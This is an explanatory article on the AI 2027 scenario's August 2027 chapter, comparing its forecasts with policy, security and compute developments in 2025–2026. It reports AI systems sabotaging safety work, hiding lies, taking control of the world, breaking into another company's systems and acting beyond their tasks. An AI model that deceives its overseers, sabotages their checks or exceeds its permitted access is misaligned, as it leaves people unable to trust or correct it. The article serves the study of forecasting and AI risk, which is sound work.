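# AI 2027's "August 2027: The Geopolitics of Superintelligence" forecast

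## What the forecast says and how it was made

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, published *AI 2027* online on 3 April 2025. It is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence could develop between mid-2025 and the end of the decade. Its authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; the forecaster Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student; and the blogger Scott Alexander. They wrote two endings. In the "race" ending, which they think more likely, AI systems with goals of their own take control and in 2030 kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the leading US company pauses for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, and humans stay in charge.

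The chapter "August 2027: The Geopolitics of Superintelligence" comes shortly before the story splits and describes how the US and Chinese governments react when they see that AI is speeding up its own development. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Nobody in the story has it yet in August. As of December 2026, August 2027 is eight months away.

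### The plot

The story follows a fictional US company, OpenBrain, whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres and trains its models mainly to do AI research. By early 2026 one of them, Agent-1, helps the company improve its algorithms 50% faster. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI efforts around DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese AI company. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, so China now has the model too. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which writes code better than any human engineer, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By June most of the company's human researchers have nothing useful to add. In July OpenBrain sells a cheaper version of Agent-3 to the public.

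In August the White House concludes that an intelligence explosion is under way, with AI systems doing most AI research and so accelerating their own progress. Officials tighten security at OpenBrain, restrict chip exports further, and draw up plans to seize rival companies' data centres or strike Chinese ones if America's lead shrinks. A smaller group plans for an AI that escapes human control, and diplomats sketch an arms control treaty that few of their colleagues want. China's leaders see the situation in much the same way, but from a weaker position. Hawks among them want action against Taiwan, while doves favour another theft from OpenBrain. China also approaches US diplomats about a treaty, without success.

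In September, OpenBrain's researchers find circumstantial evidence that the next system, Agent-4, is sabotaging their safety work. A joint committee of government officials and company leaders then votes on whether to keep using it, and the two endings follow from that vote.

### From research speed to military power

AI 2027 measures the intelligence explosion with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a company's algorithms improve with AI help than they would with humans alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week with AI yields as much progress as a week and a half without it. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September.

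The obvious limit on such a rapid speedup is compute, the processing power available for training and running AI, which no company can multiply in a month. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replies that about half of AI's gains since 2020 came from better algorithms, so tenfold algorithmic progress on the same chips would still give roughly fivefold progress overall. Sceptics respond that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. Alexander agrees that this slows progress but disputes how much. The team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and no extra chips, and most said somewhat faster, which is far short of 25 times. The rest has to come from compounding, with each small gain helping to produce the next.

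Lifland gave the condition for compounding in AXRP's episode *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. The condition comes from a model the team built after the scenario, but it is a more exact version of the underlying idea. Suppose a tenfold gain in software efficiency raises research effort by a factor of 10^M, because better AI picks better experiments. Suppose also that accumulated research, R, must grow by a factor of 10^β to produce the next tenfold gain. Efficiency then grows as R^(1/β) and effort as R^(M/β), so R grows at a rate proportional to R^(M/β). If M is larger than β, growth is faster than exponential and there is an explosion, while if M is smaller, progress continues without one.

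Nobody knows M well. The team estimates it partly from surveys about how much better the top researchers are than the median ones, and Lifland says the speed at which AI improves at choosing experiments "essentially hasn't been studied at all, publicly at least". Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objects to this part of the forecast. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast discussion with Kokotajlo in November, Erdil accepted that such a loop is possible but called the evidence too limited for high confidence. He gave the loop a 10–20% chance of happening within three years.

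If the loop does run, a small lead in time turns into a large lead in capability, and AI 2027 predicts that officials will see that as a matter of military survival. Defence staff in the story ask whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattack, or undo nuclear deterrence. The plot only requires them to believe it could, whether or not they are right. Alexander compares the trailing country to one that learns its rival will have nuclear weapons next year, and can either give in or try something desperate first. The leading country, meanwhile, is tempted to use its advantage before it fades.

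In the story, the fear of losing to China outweighs the fear of the technology itself. The President worries that the AIs may be flattering him and will betray him later, but his officials believe that slowing down would mean a catastrophic loss, so they keep going. The Chinese leadership also fears losing, but because China is behind, it concludes that it would benefit from a treaty that freezes the race and makes Washington give up its lead.

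### What a two-month lag is worth

In August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, with a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. We can convert that gap into months of ordinary progress, meaning progress at the speed of human researchers alone, but the result depends on which company's speed we use. If DeepCent needs two months at its own speed to reach OpenBrain's present position, the gap is 2 × 10 = 20 months. If the gap is what OpenBrain covers in two months at its August speed, it is 2 × 25 = 50 months, just over four years. The scenario fits a figure between these, since OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 between June and August. A steady rise would give 35 months.

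With both multipliers held at their August values, the gap then widens by 25 − 10 = 15 months of ordinary progress every month.

| Speed used to count the lag | August | One month later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCent's (10×) | 20 months | 35 months | 50 months |
| OpenBrain's (25×) | 50 months | 65 months | 80 months |

In AI 2027 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), DeepCent is still two months behind OpenBrain in October and three months behind in November. DeepCent's progress multiplier in August is the one OpenBrain had in June, so it follows OpenBrain's path at about the same pace and stays about the same number of weeks behind. Those weeks represent more and more progress because OpenBrain is accelerating. At OpenBrain's September multiplier of 50, two months of work produces 100 months of ordinary progress.

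AI 2027 qualifies the multiplier in two ways. The multiplier covers only algorithms, so total progress speeds up about half as much (5 times when the multiplier is 10). It also measures relative speed, and research runs into diminishing returns. In AI 2027's example, the cost of training a model of GPT-4's class halves every year under human research. A multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before it levelled off. Near that plateau, the leader gains little from being fast, and the follower catches up. The August reasoning therefore holds only while OpenBrain still has a lot left to discover.

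### Drafts, reviewers and role-play

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The team would write one period, ask what would happen next, and continue until they reached an ending, then scrap it and start over. Dean supplied the compute and security forecasts, and Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and technical research.

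For the months after Agent-3, the authors estimated how long humans alone would need to reach each further milestone, then divided by the multiplier. In Lifland's rough example, a step that would take people three years takes three-fifths of a year at a multiplier of 5. These calculations only partly determined the plot. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but that the published timeline and takeoff models mostly explained reasoning the team already had.

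About 25 tabletop exercises informed the political chapters. Participants role-play governments, companies or AIs and make decisions turn by turn. Much of what is public about the rules comes from people who have played. Steven Adler describes playing the AI in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months, during which the AI grew more capable. In at least some games, the AI player draws its goals at random from a set that includes friendly and hostile ones. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page has a form for anyone who wants to run the exercise. Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) published lessons from 43 sessions of a similar game, *Intelligence Rising*.

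Games like these are useful for finding moves that a lone writer would miss. They are poor evidence of how likely a move is, because the designers decide in advance how fast the AI improves and the players are guessing how a president would behave.

Lifland and his co-authors tried for some time to write a hopeful ending in which making AI safe takes longer than two or three months. He says they gave up because they could not find realistic government behaviour that would allow a pause that long.

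### Why the story runs faster than its authors expected

AI 2027 has AI that can do all human cognitive work arriving in 2027, the year its authors considered most likely. By publication, their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance was even, were later. Kokotajlo's had slipped from 2027 when the writing began to 2028, and Lifland's was about 2031. The team kept the 2027 date because moving it would have meant reworking the whole story.

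The most likely year comes before the median because these forecasts are lopsided. AI can arrive decades later than in a fast scenario but not much sooner, and those late possibilities make the median later without changing the most likely year. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pointed out in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (April 2025) that two public forecasting sites showed the same shape, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031.

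Harms also objected that the scenario is "unrealistically smooth". Someone who always picks the most plausible next step leaves out wars, tariffs on chips, scandals and sudden laws, because each is unlikely in any given month. Some surprises speed things up, but others can slow them down by much more. Lifland largely agrees. He told AXRP that if something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the likelier option will never include it. Yet over the 28 months from publication to August 2027, the chance of at least one such event is about 57%. "Maybe we should have sampled more crazy things happening," Lifland said, though he noted that any particular crazy event would have been improbable and easy for critics to attack.

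The objection weakens the August chapter more than the chapters about software, because many of these shocks start with governments. Harms expected the same month to be tense but "more chaotic and derpy", with no single company in front. The AI 2027 team has since moved toward his view on that last point. In the discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong, one team member replied that the race had turned out closer than expected and that the team's exercises do not treat the US companies as one. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely, and adds that the team could probably have foreseen it.

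### How fast reality is moving

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast each quantity in their scenario had moved compared with its predicted path. In February, they put the overall pace at about 65% of what they had predicted, though it varied considerably between quantities. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, they had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. Counting every prediction equally gives an overall pace of 75%, but they trust that method less.

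In July they revised the overall figure to about 75%. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At 70–90% of the forecast pace, the 28 months between publication and August 2027 would become about 31 to 40 months, putting the chapter's events between November 2027 and August 2028. This estimate is rough because it assumes a steady pace, while they expect compute and staff to grow more slowly and AI's own help to increase. As far as they can tell, China has not merged its AI projects, which they count as a clear miss and which matters for the geopolitics.

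The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved earlier during 2026. The team now tracks the "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This milestone is somewhat weaker than the one OpenBrain reaches in March 2027. In the spring, the project reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead, a newer member of the team, and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile runs from June 2027 to 2070. All these dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for any government decision to slow it down.

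By the November debate with Erdil, Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Patel compared their estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which were around 20% for Erdil and over 50% for Kokotajlo. They agreed that either number is high enough that governments need a plan.

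## The White House takes notice and tightens security at the labs

In AI 2027, August is the third time officials revise their view of AI. In February 2027, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Department of Defense, whose officials care most about its hacking ability. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can look for weaknesses at once, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. By May, the President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3. They agree that human-level AI is probably imminent but disagree about what will follow. Most others in government still underestimate the pace, because few of them have access to the newest models and superintelligence sounds like science fiction.

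In August, the speed of research gets the White House's attention. Officials could dismiss AI as the equivalent of a good personal assistant when it only doubled or tripled OpenBrain's pace, but now AI systems do most of the research. Officials can see this change only because OpenBrain shows it to them. In January, about 200 people at the company and 50 in government know what Agent-2 can do, not counting spies. OpenBrain briefs the White House because only the executive branch could stop the company, and an unpleasant surprise would damage relations.

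The President doubts the AIs' loyalty and asks whether the military can safely connect them to its command-and-control networks. OpenBrain replies that it has tested its systems extensively and that they obey fully. That assurance is weak, because in the April chapter Agent-3's rate of detected lies falls during training and the company's researchers cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

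In July, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove, and the gap is still growing in August. The White House responds with job training and unemployment insurance, points to a booming stock market, and continues the AI race.

### Clearances, cut connections and wiretaps

After the theft of Agent-2 in February, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. In May the company's defence contract begins requiring everyone who works on its models to get a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one, but some non-Americans, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathisers lose their roles or their jobs, the last group because officials fear they might become whistleblowers. These losses barely slow OpenBrain's research because AI already does so much of the work. But they remove some of the people most likely to raise an alarm, a few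 months before the remaining researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work.

One spy, who is not a Chinese national, gets through the clearances. AI 2027 leaves the motive open, suggesting blackmail, sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party, or a mistaken belief about who receives the secrets. In August the government orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further and wiretaps its employees. The wiretaps expose the spy, who is China's last source inside the company, but Beijing already has the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, the two systems that matter most that autumn.

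The White House also brings in its partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Until August, these allies know very little. OpenBrain had agreed to let Britain's AI institute see its models before deployment, but deployment meant only release outside the company, so the agreement never covered a model that OpenBrain used solely for its own research. The allies now get useful information and limited remote access to some isolated copies of Agent-3, without holding its weights. The White House wants their goodwill in case of a conflict with China.

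### Why weights and ideas need different protection

AI 2027 and its security supplement use a five-level security scale from RAND, a US research organisation. A company at level 2 can withstand low-priority attacks by capable hacking groups. Level 3 adds protection against insiders and the best criminal gangs, and levels 4 and 5 add protection against states. OpenBrain is at level 2 in early 2026 and reaches level 3 by the middle of the year, but China still steals Agent-2.

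Agent-3's weights are large, at about 10 terabytes, so OpenBrain can slow a theft by closing most of the fast connections out of its data centres. According to the AI Futures Project, a repeat of the February theft would then need more than three months to get all the weights out. To move 10 terabytes in 90 days, a thief would have to send about 1.3 megabytes every second without a break, and each extra day would give the monitors another chance to notice. However, data centres that train a model together must exchange weights quickly, so OpenBrain keeps those links open with more monitoring and an extra layer of encryption. An operation with a billion-dollar budget and a thousand experts might still succeed, though US intelligence expects to see the preparations.

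Measures such as closing network connections do not protect algorithmic secrets. Many of these ideas are simple enough to explain aloud, so a researcher who understands one can tell it to outsiders. OpenBrain's employees go to parties in San Francisco and share houses with people from rival AI companies. Protecting the secrets requires controlling whom the company hires, how much each employee learns, and whom they talk to. Clearances and wiretaps help with this, but they intrude on employees far more than a closed network connection does.

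Stealing a model from OpenBrain gives its rival DeepCent a one-time gain that shrinks in value as OpenBrain develops better models, while a steady supply of stolen ideas improves every model DeepCent trains itself.

### Harms's objection to the awakening

Max Harms of MIRI doubts that governments "wake up" at all. He argues that most people change their minds gradually unless a large event forces them, and that even then they change them only a little. He considers the release of ChatGPT such an event, and it convinced most people only that AI is probably important. Harms expects many national security officials to be very worried in 2027, especially about cyberattacks. He finds it plausible that the Department of Defense will rank AI second among its priorities, but does not believe that President Trump will. He expects that Trump will still not "really get it" after being briefed, and that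 he is too unpredictable to defer to his advisers as the president in the scenario does.

Harms is equally sceptical about security. AI 2027 leaves one spy in OpenBrain after the clearances, but he expects several in every major Western lab, and probably at least one Western spy at China's central AI site. He also expects companies to keep few secrets on purpose, because they need to release models to attract investors and staff, and because employees and chief executives love to talk about their successes.

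The plot of AI 2027 could answer the first part of this objection, since officials in it learn in stages from February to August. The disagreement is about where the process ends. In AI 2027, the government comes to understand the intelligence explosion and organises itself around it. In Harms's version, the White House also begins to force the labs together, but it does so in October and because of reports that China has taken the lead, which a president can respond to without any opinion on how fast AI research is going.

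The part about secrecy matters more to the forecast, because if ideas leak freely among US companies and to China, no company can turn a few weeks' head start into years of extra progress, and the fear that drives the August chapter is less justified.

### RAND's exercises

RAND has simulated a similar meeting in its "Day After AGI" series, and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can match people across most cognitive work. Each run resembles a crisis meeting of the National Security Council's principals, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the participants consider options from their staffs and recommend one to the president.

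Each run had two turns. In the first, US intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading US company asked for government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI.

Participants spent much of their effort deciding whether to believe these claims. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, and their own views on this shaped what they recommended. Those who expected such an advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Some worried less about the danger to humanity than about falling behind, and wanted to speed up US progress or counter China's. Others put more weight on safety and were willing to give up some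 of America's lead for an understanding with China. Participants often supported more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving companies access to classified data.

These results favour Harms on one point. AI 2027's officials agree in August that an intelligence explosion is under way, while RAND's participants could not settle whether the technical claims they were given were true. But belief in a lasting first-mover advantage did push participants in the direction the scenario predicts. The exercise by Predd and colleagues cannot show whether officials would notice the explosion in the first place, because it gave participants two dramatic announcements, whereas the evidence in the scenario is a research pace that builds up over months.

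### Washington in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. When Douthat asked whether the United States might pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. The fictional White House reasons the same way two years later, though the fact that one official read the forecast is weak evidence about the administration's policy.

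The administration's first large step in 2026 was a cybersecurity measure, the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which Trump signed on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) summarises it as an effort to strengthen cyber defences and work with companies on secure AI. The text in the Federal Register sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. It also creates a voluntary framework under which the government can get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* explains that a group including the National Security Agency (NSA) draws up a secret benchmark, which the NSA uses to decide which models count as frontier models. Companies can ask whether a system still in development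 is likely to qualify.

The voluntary approach soon became more coercive. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a "de facto" licensing system, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

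These officials are looking at a different stage of a model's life from the one that matters in the scenario. Early access and export controls apply mainly when a company wants other people to use its system. In August 2027, OpenBrain's most important models are the ones it keeps for its own research, so a check before release would not cover them, just as Britain's agreement with OpenBrain does not.

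### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that the new term applies across the executive branch.

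The order's use of "superintelligence" does not confirm the forecast, because the word has changed its meaning. AI 2027 reserves it for AI that far surpasses the best humans, while the order applies it to everything the government used to call AI, including systems already in use. Officials can therefore adopt the word without believing that AI is accelerating its own development. In the scenario, one obstacle is that superintelligence sounds like science fiction. The change may have made the word sound less so, but it also leaves officials without a separate name for what the scenario describes.

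The administration built an institution around the new name. In September, Trump and the chief executives of AI companies signed an accord on super intelligence that he has called "morally binding", which suggests that it has little legal force. On 4 October, the week after a meeting with company leaders, he announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) names its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs it; Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; Andrew Ferguson; and Scott Kupor. Clayton also runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

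The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. That gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

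Incidents seem to have shaped this agenda more than research speed did. Michael is building a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. Stan describes the Force's first case as an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. "Model control" comes close to the fictional President's worry about loyalty. But officials will learn from the reporting system only when something has gone wrong, and a lab can speed up its research tenfold without a reportable incident.

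### The listening device at OpenAI

The closest parallel to the scenario's last spy came to light in October. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. According to Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, the company then went through security footage and put a camera in the room, which recorded an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, checking behind the television. Staff also found a similar device in a bag that held Alfozan's wallet. The FBI arrested Alfozan, a Saudi national, on 9 October. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

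It is disputed whether this was espionage for a state. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a Saudi AI project. They also told the court about a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). However, he is charged with intercepting conversations or trying to do so. He has pleaded not guilty, and the trial is due to begin in January, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports.

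On 24 November a magistrate judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes the defence motion as saying that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" of trade secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent. The judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December.

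If the allegations are true, they fit AI 2027's account of what is hard to protect. The recorder was meant to capture conversations in a room where executives discussed research and product plans, and limits on network traffic would not have stopped it. The scenario's government catches its spy by wiretapping employees, whereas here the company found the bug itself and then called the FBI. One case does not show how many spies are in the labs, and the alleged connection is to Saudi Arabia, which is not part of the scenario's race.

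Officials still quickly linked the arrest to that race. In the Justice Department's announcement, which CFW (2026) reposted on a forum as *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, Clayton said the arrest showed why winning "the global super intelligence race" was a matter of national security and why the new Force was so important. The arrest cannot have prompted the Force, which Trump had announced five days earlier.

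### How much research AI was doing in 2026

Research speed, the scenario's trigger, was rising during this period. In September Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI used a different measure in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the share of assigned research tasks that its agents completed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it estimated that share at 46% in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

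Anthropic's number can be roughly compared with a progress multiplier, although neither number is one. If AI leads 26% of the work and people lead 74%, total output is 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times what people lead. By the same formula, a multiplier of 10 would require AI to lead 90% of the work, and the August 2027 figure of 25 would require 96%. The calculation treats all work as equally valuable. It leaves out time spent supervising Claude and any shortage of compute, which lower the true figure, and Claude's help with work led by people, which raises it. Even so, by this estimate Anthropic in August 2026 was well short of the point at which the fictional officials change their minds.

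In 2026 the White House acted against a lab within days over the release of models, before anyone had presented it with an intelligence explosion. Its actions therefore do not show how it would respond to a multiplier of 25. Officials would not need a secret briefing to notice an intelligence explosion, because two leading companies now publish figures on their own automation. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, seven months after the White House takes notice in AI 2027.

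## Plans to protect America's lead: chips, seized data centres, strikes and Taiwan

In August 2027 the fictional White House tightens chip exports and draws up two further plans in case America's lead shrinks. One would use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to take data centres from OpenBrain's US rivals and give them to OpenBrain. The other, which the Pentagon prepares as a last resort, is a physical attack on Chinese data centres. Meanwhile, Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, the source of most American AI chips. The US and China had already moved forces around the island in February, after the theft of Agent-2.

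### Who holds the compute

All four measures are meant to change who has compute. In AI 2027's forecast for August, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute, all US companies together have 70%, and China has 10%. Seizing rivals' data centres would raise OpenBrain's share to 50% and its advantage over DeepCent from 2:1 to 5:1.

According to a footnote, a single site holds the equivalent of 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 60% of China's compute. China therefore has about 8.3 million H100-equivalents (5 million ÷ 0.6). If that is 10% of the world's compute, the world total is about 83 million.

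| | Before seizure | After seizure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 16.7 million (20%) | 41.7 million (50%) |
| Other US companies | 41.7 million (50%) | 16.7 million (20%) |
| China | 8.3 million (10%) | 8.3 million (10%) |
| Rest of the world | 16.7 million (20%) | 16.7 million (20%) |

The government would have to take 25 million H100-equivalents, three-fifths of the other US companies' compute. OpenBrain would then have 2.5 times as much compute as before. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects that the leading company's compute will grow by a factor of 3.4 each year, so the seizure would be worth about nine months of normal growth.

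Dean's totals are somewhat lower than those in the table. He forecasts 60 million H100-equivalents worldwide during Agent-3's training and 80 million during Agent-4's, with the leading company averaging 12 million in the third quarter of 2027. If China has 12% of the world's compute, as Dean forecasts, the world total falls to 69 million and OpenBrain's 20% share to 14 million, which removes much of the difference.

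A footnote to the September chapter is much further off. It gives OpenBrain 100 million H100-equivalents, which is Dean's forecast for the entire world in December 2027. This looks like a mistake, but the story's timing depends on it. In the footnote, a large part of OpenBrain's cluster can train Agent-4 in about three weeks. With 16.7 million H100-equivalents at the footnote's 40% efficiency, the whole cluster would need about ten weeks to perform the 4 × 10^28 operations required.

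The forecast shares look reasonable so far. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States has about 75% of total performance and China 15%.

### Export controls loosened before they tightened

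Export controls only affect new chips, but most AI chips are new. Dean expects 100 million H100-equivalents to exist at the end of 2027, 60 million of them produced that year. A country that gets no new chips for a year would therefore lose more than half its share of the world's compute.

But China has other sources of chips. In the scenario, it gains 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026: 800,000 from Huawei, 450,000 from smugglers and 250,000 from legal imports. A stricter rule directly stops only the legal imports, and its effect on smuggling depends on enforcement.

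The Trump administration has changed direction several times on chip exports to China. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, it halted AI chip exports in April 2025, then three months later let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a processor designed to meet the US limits. In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department introduced case-by-case reviews of licence applications for the H200 and similar chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

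Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in its third quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company told analysts on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them.

That same week the government closed a large loophole. Chinese companies had been able to rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule on 15 November to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments, and it took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters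 or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers.

This is close to what the fictional White House does in August 2027, but it came nine months earlier and for different motives. No intelligence explosion prompted the rule, and Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) points out that it came as Trump was preparing for talks with Xi Jinping. The administration sold chips one year and restricted them the next, so it may also relax this rule as part of a deal.

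Chip smuggling into China seems to be larger than AI 2027 forecast. The research firm SemiAnalysis says its data shows that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Dean assumes that a data centre needs 0.7 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, depending on the age of the chips, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly 1.2 to 2.1 million H100-equivalents. The scenario has smugglers bringing in 450,000 in the year to mid-2026. The comparison is rough, because the SemiAnalysis total may cover several years and comes from one firm. If the comparison is about right, Dean was correct to assume that enforcement would stay poor.

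Enforcement has since become a political issue. A scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, started a debate over whether the United States does enough to keep its chips out of China (PBS News, *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies to verify who is using its chips and where, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Checks like these matter more to China's supply than another ban on legal sales, which Nvidia has already stopped.

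### Taking data centres from rival companies

AI 2027 says that the seizure would be a "political and legal nightmare" if the rival chief executives resisted, and suggests that the government could buy them off. The DPA is also weaker than the plot implies, because Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The main power left is to make companies put defence orders first and to allocate materials, services and facilities. The president could plausibly use it to make cloud companies serve OpenBrain before other customers, which would have much the same effect without a change of owner.

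Ownership also complicates seizing data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five US cloud companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. Google competes with other AI labs, but it also rents chips to Anthropic and has signed a cloud deal with OpenAI. Anthropic rents an entire data centre from xAI, another rival. If the government seized a trailing lab's data centres, it could cut off compute that the leading lab rents.

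The plan would also take nearly all the compute that several labs have. In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, Anthropic uses 11% of the world's compute, xAI 12% and Meta's AI developers 6%. Their combined 29% is close to the 30 percentage points that the seizure would transfer.

A more basic problem is that there may be no single leading company like OpenBrain. Harms of MIRI calls it "very wrong" to assume one front-runner with competitors at least three months behind. He expects the labs to stay close because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results, and because spies spread the remaining secrets. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions, they estimated the gap between the top US companies at zero to two months, compared with the three to nine they had forecast.

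The seizure makes some sense if OpenBrain has a nine-month lead, because the trailing labs are using their chips to rediscover things it already knows, and the country loses little by stopping them. If the lead is only one month, their research is nearly as good as OpenBrain's, and the government would be shutting down good teams to help a company that might be in second place by the next model release. Merging the labs would still reduce duplicated work by pooling their chips and researchers, but Harms expects employees' loyalty to their own companies to obstruct a merger. The plan is also less necessary in a close race, because China then has to overtake several American labs instead of one.

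### The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic

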